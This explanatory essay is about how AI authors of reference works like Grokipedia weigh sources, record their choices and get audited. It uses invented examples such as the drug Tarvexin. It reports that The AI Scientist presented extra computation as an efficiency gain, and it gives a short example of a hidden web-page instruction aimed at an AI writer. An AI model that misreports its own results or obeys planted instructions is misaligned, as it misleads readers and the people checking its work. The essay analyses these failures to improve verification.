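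Suppose an AI author finds a page about Tarvexin, an invented migraine drug, published by the Headache Safety Institute. The page has footnotes and a sober tone, but nothing on it shows that the drug's manufacturer funds the institute. A search for the institute's funders might reveal this in a minute.

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to automate background checks on media sources. A program runs seven standard searches about a source, and a language model adds each answer to a written summary. The searches excluded the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, and any page linking to it, so the model couldn't copy the site's verdict.

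A written summary of a source's reliability is more useful than a score because it includes reasons. An author who learns that a newspaper has strong court reporters and no science desk can trust it on a verdict and look elsewhere for a drug's side effects. Authors can also use the summary for every later article that cites the newspaper, at least until the newspaper changes owners.

Background checks fail when nobody else has written about the source. A search for Tarnbridge's weekly newspaper may return only the paper's own page about itself. Critics can also copy one another or have their own motives, so the author has to weigh their reliability too. When the search finds nothing useful, testing some of the paper's claims against records is better than judging the paper by its design.

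### What AI developers' guidelines cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends the models in its products to behave. An early version, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, requires models to assume that text in files, quotations or tool output contains "untrusted data" and to treat any instructions in it as information rather than orders.

This rule protects an AI author from a web page with a hidden line telling it to describe Tarvexin as harmless. It doesn't help with a page that claims nobody taking Tarvexin had a liver injury, because that claim isn't an instruction. The rule applies equally to a systematic review and a forum post, so calling a source "untrusted" here doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

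OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. The early version ranked users above tools, but developers shouldn't treat that as a ranking of reliability. If a user claims that Tarnbridge has 12,000 inhabitants and a search tool returns the census table, the user has more authority over what the article should cover, but the table is better evidence of the population.

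Guidelines could still be a good place for rules about evidence, because some companies train their models on them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's model Claude. A rule learned in training might have more effect than the Icelandic service's list, which was only in the model's instructions.

### Reporting a disagreement or leaving the claim out

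After weighing the sources, the author may still be only 89% sure that the mill is unprotected. If an encyclopedia stated 100 claims without qualification, and each had an 89% chance of being true, about 11 would be wrong.

Whether 89% is enough depends on the harm an error would do. Let *g* be the benefit of a correct statement, *h* the harm of a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the claim is correct. Stating the claim is better than leaving it out if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which means *p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*). If an error does three times as much harm as a correct statement does good, the threshold is 75%. If it does nine times as much, the threshold is 90%, so the author shouldn't state a claim outright at 89%. These values are rough judgments, but an accusation of fraud clearly needs a much higher threshold than the opening year of a café.

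The author can also describe the evidence: "The national heritage registry does not list the mill, although several travel websites describe it as protected." That sentence is almost certainly true whether or not the mill is protected. It is worth including if readers are likely to see the other answer elsewhere or might be considering buying the building.

The author should check that sources really disagree before reporting a disagreement. The two population figures for Tarnbridge described different areas, and other figures differ only because they come from different years. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that makes this distinction for facts that change over time. It keeps both the older and the newer value, uses the question to decide which to put first, and marks as unresolved any conflict it can't explain.

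An article should report a disagreement when reliable, independent sources are on both sides, as when two historians who have read the same archive date a mill differently. It usually shouldn't when one side is a single careless website, because naming the website would make a mistake look like a serious position. *ConflictScore* acknowledges that its measure of how models handle conflicting evidence treats all documents equally, so a conspiracy website can create a conflict as easily as a good source can.

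An AI author should leave some claims out even when it can attribute them to a source. If the only evidence that a Tarnbridge councillor took bribes is an anonymous blog, the author should omit the claim, because adding "according to a blog" does little to protect the councillor. It should also omit claims that are both doubtful and trivial, such as conflicting accounts of the mill's paint, because readers gain nothing from them.

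*ERA* (2026) describes training a model to withhold its answer when the evidence is uncertain or conflicting. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a test of whether the evidence is sufficient, in which disagreement between documents counts as a reason not to answer. Abstaining suits a chatbot that has to give one short answer, but an encyclopedia that omitted every disputed point would leave out much of what people consult it for. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) argues for explaining why an answer is uncertain instead of always producing one fluent reply, which is closer to what a good encyclopedist does.

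*ArbGraph* (2026) describes settling conflicts between pieces of evidence before the model starts writing, because an error in a key claim can spread through the rest of a long article. If the author decides in the second paragraph that the mill is protected, it may go on to explain which law protects the mill and why the owner couldn't demolish it. But settling a conflict early can hide it from anyone who checks the article later. *EvoTrustRAG* avoids this by keeping each rejected fact in a separate record, with the supporting passage and the system's confidence in its decision.

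How developers score a system can discourage it from leaving things out. In the Icelandic test, 70% of the answers from the approved articles contained a statement that the archive lacked enough information. Under the review form, such answers usually counted as failures to answer the question, although Einarsson and colleagues consider them close to what a public service should want. A developer who picked the system that answered the most questions would have chosen the one that cited the worse sources.

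### New and minority findings

A new finding can look like a lone dissenter because other sources haven't caught up with it. Suppose the national drug regulator reported last week that one in 300 patients over 70 had a liver injury while taking Tarvexin. No newspaper has covered the report, and every other page repeats the systematic review's figure of one in 1,000. Those pages are no evidence against the regulator, because their authors wrote them before the report existed. (The figures also cover different patients, so both could be right.)

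Estimating reliability from agreement works badly here. If the program treats the two rates as answers to one question, it lowers the regulator's reliability score for publishing the new rate first, and restores it only when enough other pages change. Favouring recent documents is a crude remedy. Pan and colleagues lowered a document's credibility by one level for each fixed period between its publication and the question. That makes sense for news, but it would lower the credibility of the 1911 census as a source on Tarnbridge's population that year.

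The author should still be careful with a surprising result. Suppose a claim had only a 5% chance of being true before anyone reported it, and a regulator that is right 95% of the time now reports that it is true. The prior odds are 1 to 19, and the report multiplies them by 19, so the probability becomes 50%. A second source of the same quality raises it to 95%, but only if that source investigated the claim independently. A newspaper story about the regulator's report would leave it at 50%.

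One good source is therefore usually enough to report an unexpected finding, along with who found it and when, but not enough to state it as settled. The article on Tarvexin could give the review's figure first and then add that the regulator has since reported a higher rate among patients over 70. Because the finding concerns a possible danger to patients, the author should not wait for famous newspapers to cover it. Waiting would do little harm if the finding were merely curious, such as a new theory about how the drug got its name.

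A minority view needs different treatment if specialists have already examined it. Suppose one researcher has argued for ten years that Tarvexin never harms the liver, but three independent teams have tested the claim and found injuries. Other researchers now disagree with it because of those tests. The author can check whether specialists have examined a view by searching for replies to it, not just repetitions of it. If it finds no replies, it can record the date and search again in a few months.

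## How can source choices be checked across a very large reference work?

If each of Grokipedia's six million articles makes 50 factual claims, checking every claim's source at two minutes each would take one person ten million hours, or about 5,000 working years. Checkers therefore have to read samples or rely on software, and both are much faster if the author kept notes.

### What to write down

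When an AI author decides that the invented town of Tarnbridge has 8,412 inhabitants, the finished article shows a sentence and a footnote. A checker can't tell from these whether the author ever saw the property firm's figure of 12,000, or why it preferred the census. To make the choice checkable, the author would need to keep a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No. 40717: "Tarnbridge had 8,412 inhabitants in 2021." |
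| Passage relied on | Census table, row "Tarnbridge (town)": 8,412 residents. Copy saved. |
| Seen and rejected | Property firm's website: 12,000, but a note says this includes nearby villages. Tourist board: 12,000, copied from the firm. |
| Searches | "Tarnbridge population"; "Tarnbridge census 2021" |
| Date read | November 12, 2026 |
| Reason | The census office counted residents, and its figure covers only the town. |
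| Written by | Name and version of the model |

A checker can test each entry separately by looking for the number in the census row and in the firm's note about the villages. The searches matter too, because the record can't list a page that the author never found. If every search had included "12,000", the checker would know to try one without it.

A checker should be more cautious about the reason a model gives for choosing a source, because in Naphade's test a model usually failed to name the passage that had mattered most to its answer. The checker should judge the reason as an argument, which may be good or bad, and not rely on it to explain what caused the choice.

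*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a format for such records, consisting of a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each source has an address, an excerpt and a time, and each reasoning step is labelled with the model that took it. Links show whether one entry supports, contradicts or refines another, and "supports" links also have a strength from 0 to 1.

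The format builds on PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes how something came about in terms of *entities* (such as a census page or an article), *activities* (a search or a round of drafting) and *agents* (a model or the company running it). A developer could use it to record that a model opened the census page and then produced the article on Tarnbridge. As Rasheed and colleagues point out, such a record shows what the system did, but not which sentence depends on the census or whether the census supports it.

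Rasheed and colleagues dispute some developers' view that ordinary activity logs are enough, citing The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. It reported that it had made training a model more efficient, but its method had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. The logs showed which code had run, but outside evaluators needed hours to work out that the system had presented higher accuracy as efficiency.

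The proposal also has four measures of how checkable a text is. Suppose the Tarnbridge article makes 40 claims and has 50 pairs of a claim and a cited source:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that a checker can trace back to a source. If 36 of the 40 are traceable, it is 90%.
- **Soundness** is the share of pairs in which the source supports the claim. If 40 of the 50 do, it is 80%.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between the sources that the system reports. If the sources conflict on five points and it reports two, the score is 40%.
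- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

An author can score well on all four measures with poor sources, because none of them measures whether a source is right. The third measure also rewards narrow searching, since an author that found only the property firm and the tourist board would have no conflict to report. The proposal illustrates the measures with a made-up example and doesn't test them on a working encyclopedia.

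Records of source choices would be cheap to store. At two kilobytes each, 300 million records would take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Saving whole pages would take far more space, but most checks require only the cited passage.

### How many articles to read

A program can match every footnote against a list of barred sites, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did for nearly all of Grokipedia at launch. Sampling is for checks that require reading, such as whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

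A small random sample is enough to reveal a common fault. At launch, 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited a source that Wikipedia blacklists. The chance that none of 100 random articles would have cited one is 0.945¹⁰⁰, or about 0.35%, so one person could have discovered the problem in a week. Measuring how common the fault is takes a larger sample, because if six of the 100 articles cited a blacklisted source, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

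It is much harder to show that a serious fault is rare. Suppose the developers want to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one article in 10,000 falsely accuses a living person of a crime. If they check *n* random articles and find no false accusation, *n* must be large enough that a rate of one in 10,000 would rarely produce such a clean result:

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Finding no errors in *n* checks puts the true error rate below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks. At half an hour per article, that is 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years for one person.

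The test is also easy to fail. An encyclopedia with half the permitted error rate would get through 30,000 checks without an error only 22% of the time. If the checkers find one false accusation, they need about 47,000 checks in total to reach the same conclusion. Checkers who overlook half of the errors need to check twice as many articles. An encyclopedia of six million articles that passes could still contain up to 600 false accusations.

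Developers can make better use of their checking time by reading more of the articles in which an error would do the most harm. A wrong dose or a false account of a tenant's rights can hurt a reader, and a false accusation can hurt the person accused. Disputed topics belong in this group because bad sources are more common there. Blacklisted sources appeared in 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects, roughly four times the overall share. Even if this is mostly because those articles are longer, a checker will still find more bad sources there.

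Checkers who sample risky subjects more heavily need to correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate. Suppose medicine, law, biography and disputed topics make up 10% of an encyclopedia's articles. Checkers read 500 articles from this group and find errors in 20 (4%), then read 500 from the rest and find errors in 5 (1%). The raw error rate is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the encyclopedia gives an overall estimate of 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.3%.

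Checkers could also prioritise widely read articles. Grokipedia's counter shows more than 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama, according to DiResta and Robertson, while millions of minor pages have none. But the counter may be a poor guide to human readership. The Obama article alone averages more views a month than the 6.7 million visits that the analytics firm Similarweb estimated for the whole site in June, so programs may account for many of the views. An unread article can also matter if a chatbot repeats its mistakes.

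### When most alarms are false

Software can check every reference, but its own mistakes may outnumber the faults it is looking for. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes this happening in an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. Its first version, from January, reported that 17.0% of the surveys' citations led to no real work. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter repeated the audit. The November version puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

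The first program had read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF can remove the space between a reference's identification number and the next word. The program looked up the garbled number, found nothing and counted the reference as a "phantom". It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted no references at all from 16 of the 50 papers. None of its 939 phantoms was a fabricated reference. The new audit automatically confirmed that 652 were real works, and 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists.

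For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files, which keep each reference intact, and counted failed lookups separately, so an offline database no longer made a reference look fake. The software confirmed 8,645 of the 9,012 references it could check. İlter reviewed another 326 with help from the AI model Claude and judged 13 to be fabricated. Nobody else checked those verdicts, and most of them were based on records the software had already found. But only four references remained undecided, and counting them all as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate to 0.19%.

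When only 0.14% of references are fabricated, even a very good detection program raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among 100,000 references, it would catch 133 of the 140 fabricated ones, but it would also flag about 999 of the 99,860 real ones. Only about 12% of its 1,132 alarms would be correct.

The software in the second audit did about equally badly before anyone reviewed its results. Of the 49 references it flagged as possible fabrications, only five (10%) were fabricated. The other 44 were fewer than 0.5% of the references that weren't fabricated, but there were about 9,000 of those, so even a low error rate produced mostly wrong flags. The software also missed eight of the 13 fabrications because their titles resembled those of real works.

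The same program would be much more useful against a more common fault:

| Share of references that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.14% | 12% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 30% | 98% |

In the tests described earlier, about a third or more of AI-written citations failed to support the text, so false alarms are less of a problem when checking for support. But judging support is harder than looking up a title, and most checkers will wrongly fail more than 1% of good citations.

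No program should delete a reference because it was flagged once. A second, equally accurate checker would flag about 126 fabricated references and about 10 real ones among the 1,132 already flagged, so 93% of the references flagged twice would be fabricated. This works only if the two checkers make different mistakes. For example, databases of academic work often omit theses and workshop papers, so two programs that search the same database will flag the same theses.

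Nine of the 13 fabrications were mixtures of real parts. One had the correct identification number for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper, but an invented list of authors and a title with "with GPT-4" added to the end. A program that only looked up the number would have approved it. (Another reference, to a paper that İlter couldn't trace, had an author called "The AI Guy".)

Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two of the 50 papers. Someone who checked every reference in five papers picked at random would have missed both of those papers 81% of the time. A checker who finds a fabricated reference should therefore check the rest of that article, and then other articles that the same model wrote at about the same time.

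These figures come from academic papers, and the audit tested only whether the cited works existed. An AI encyclopedia's rate could be much higher or lower.

### Can a model do the reading?

Checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading both. A model judge can do this for millions of claims, but how well it agrees with people depends on the question. In the tests described earlier, a model judge agreed closely with people on whether quotes supported medical claims, but that test covered only 70 claims. Software and people assigned the same error type to citations 76% of the time. Models disagreed so widely about whether articles on politicians were neutral that no reader could agree with all of them.

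People also disagree with one another, as the researchers who checked Wikipedia biographies did, so a judge that disagrees with one annotator isn't necessarily wrong.

A high agreement figure can hide a useless judge. If 95% of an encyclopedia's claims have proper support, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Researchers should instead publish the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, *s*, and the share of supported claims that it wrongly fails, *a*. If the judge fails a share *f* of all claims, anyone can then estimate the true share of unsupported claims:

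true share = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose a judge fails 30% of an encyclopedia's claims and catches 80% of the unsupported ones. If it wrongly fails 10% of supported claims, the true share of unsupported claims is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. If it wrongly fails 20%, the true share is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. The 30% figure could therefore be almost right or nearly double the true share. A test on 70 claims can't show which, because it may include only a dozen or so unsupported ones.

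The judge may also miss the same errors that the author makes. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the reviewing component of a research agent often receives the same evidence as the writing component, so it checks whether the report is consistent with that evidence but can't detect what is missing. A reviewer that receives only the property firm's page and the tourist board's page will approve 12,000 for Tarnbridge. Letting the reviewer run its own search would help, though it may use the same query if it is the same model as the author.

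Grokipedia went further and let one model both propose and approve changes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), based on data from Columbia University's Tow Center, found that Grok was making more than three quarters of the suggested edits by early this year. Grok accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it wasn't simply approving its own work. In one case it suggested adding a quarrel with a Fox News host to a politician's article, then rejected the suggestion because it would distract from more notable events.

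That is a sensible decision about what to include, but it doesn't show that Grok can catch its own factual errors. On January 31, the day after a new batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein came out, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, though the new batch mentioned him several times.

To estimate how many errors checkers miss, two of them can read the same articles separately. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 30 errors on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors. If the two work independently, the second probably found about half of all the errors too, which makes the total about 100. The two lists contain 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. But this estimate leaves out errors that neither checker can detect. If there were another 100 of those, the calculation would still give 100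 instead of 200.

Developers can test for such blind spots by planting errors in a private copy of the encyclopedia. They might replace 200 correct population figures with figures for a wider area, then count how many the judge flags. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since a judge that flags a population of nine billion may still accept an incorrect figure of 12,000.

### Who should do the checking?

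Wikipedia leaves checking to anyone who chooses to do it. The site keeps every version of every article, along with the editors' arguments, and a reader who objects can change the text. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. The invented name "Brazilian aardvark" stayed in the encyclopedia for about six years, but a journalist who looked into it was able to use the article's history to find the edit that introduced it.

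A company's own reviewers can see more than any outsider, including the pages the model rejected and the instructions it followed, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. According to a New York Times analysis that CJR mentions, Musk has intervened to change specific Grok answers. Internal review is probably the quickest way to find errors, but readers have little reason to accept a company's published error rate unless outsiders can repeat some of the checks.

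Outside researchers can check source choices across a very large reference work if they have a copy of the text. Triedman and Mantzarlis had to download their own copy of Grokipedia, so their results describe only three days in October 2025. DiResta and Robertson wanted to study the site's most popular pages, but it has no public ranking. They typed the 10,000 most common words in its page titles into the search box and collected the suggested pages, more than 300,000 of them. A regular public download with page views and earlier versions would have made this work unnecessary for both teams.

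Readers have knowledge that the other checkers lack, especially about themselves and their own towns. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage (2026) describes a biography whose personal details were accurate but whose criticism cited articles that don't exist and episodes that never happened. Savage then heard from an experienced Wikipedia editor who used the name Virginia Belmont and had submitted more than 100 corrections to Grokipedia. She couldn't edit the text, so she had to cite sources and persuade the AI to make the changes.

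Readers' corrections are a poor substitute for checking a sample, because people report what they happen to read and care about. They also depend on very few volunteers. In DiResta and Robertson's data, 13 people made 42.6% of human suggestions, and one of them submitted more than 8,000. If three or four of these people lost interest, corrections could fall sharply without the encyclopedia becoming more accurate.

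### Grokipedia's unannounced halt

Around April 24, 2026, Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggestions, and xAI didn't tell readers. Grok had once decided on suggestions in a median of about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson became suspicious when they saw suggestions that had been pending for more than six weeks.

Across 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions, they found no decision from the previous three months. On the ChatGPT page, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and decided on none since. They had first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, but the article on a second-division football club had stalled in the same way as the largest political articles.

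To test whether the articles had been changing unnoticed, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. None of the text had changed. If pages with archived copies are typical of the site, the 3/*n* shortcut puts the share of changed pages below about 0.6%.

Factual updates made up 97% of suggestions, and Grok had been accepting 76.5% of those, so spam doesn't explain the halt. Grokipedia's automated systems, which had made 57.8% of all suggestions, stopped in stages between March and mid-April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. New ones had been arriving at about 216 a week, which would add up to roughly 3,000 since April, so much of the backlog may be older than the halt if both figures cover the same pages.

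The record of past decisions had also changed. Grokipedia attached each suggestion to a highlighted passage, and a mass rewrite on March 14 seems to have removed many of those passages. The site then relabelled accepted suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". For example, Grok had approved ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their contents.

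DiResta and Robertson could tell only because the Tow Center had saved the earlier decisions from a public feed that has since disappeared. A more durable log would give each claim a permanent number, like 40717 in the record for Tarnbridge, and add new decisions without overwriting old ones. If each article also showed the date of its last review, anyone could have noticed the halt within days.

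Updates resumed in late September. Монахова reported on September 30, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, that Grok had checked the articles on Obama and Musk. The return seems only partial. In November, Adair described the site as "still a hot mess", with many articles out of date.

### Correcting every article that used the same source

A checker who finds an error should look for others with the same cause. Grokipedia cited a ranking of indie songs for the death of the singer Feist's father. There was nothing wrong with the ranking itself, so the line only needed a citation to a page that reports the death. But if the property firm includes nearby villages in its figure for every town, every population taken from the firm is suspect. And when an AI author merges two men called Bill Adair, the fault is in how it tells people apart, so the developers should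 check other people who share a name, whatever the sources.

Searching the footnotes for a bad source won't find every claim it affected. Suppose 1,200 claims cite the property firm and another 700 cite pages that copied it. For 100 more, the author cited a different page but chose it because it agreed with the firm. The search would find only 1,200 of these 2,000 claims. A checker could find the other 800 only if the author recorded where its sources got their figures, which pages it rejected, and why.

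Deleting the footnotes would make matters worse, because the numbers would stay in the articles without a cited source. The author should look for an independent source for each claim, starting with the claims that could do the most harm. If it finds one, it can correct both the text and the footnote. Otherwise it should remove the claim, or name the firm in the sentence and explain what the figure covers.

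Replacing every link to a popular source is too much work for volunteers. Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today when its editors blacklisted the site in February, and at five minutes per link, replacing them all would take 29 working years. An AI author could work through such a list much faster, but if it corrected 2,000 population claims and got 2% of them wrong, it would add 40 new errors. Somebody should read a sample of its corrections before they are published.

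Sources can also be discredited long after an article has cited them. By 2024, the publisher Wiley's investigation of fraudulent papers in its Hindawi journals had led to more than 11,300 retractions, according to Rasheed and colleagues. An encyclopedia that cited one of these papers might still pass every check that its sources support its claims, because the text of a retracted paper usually stays the same. The encyclopedia's author therefore has to check regularly whether publishers have retracted the papers it cites.

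İlter's audit shows how a correction can slip past a checker. Suppose an AI encyclopedia stated in March that 17% of citations in survey papers about language models lead nowhere, and linked to the January version of the audit. The November version, which has since replaced it, withdraws that figure. But the link still works, the page is on the right topic, and "17.0%" appears in the first sentence of the summary, so a hurried judge might approve the citation. If the AI that wrote the entry saved the passage it relied on, a program can search the current page for those words and alert an editor when they are gone.
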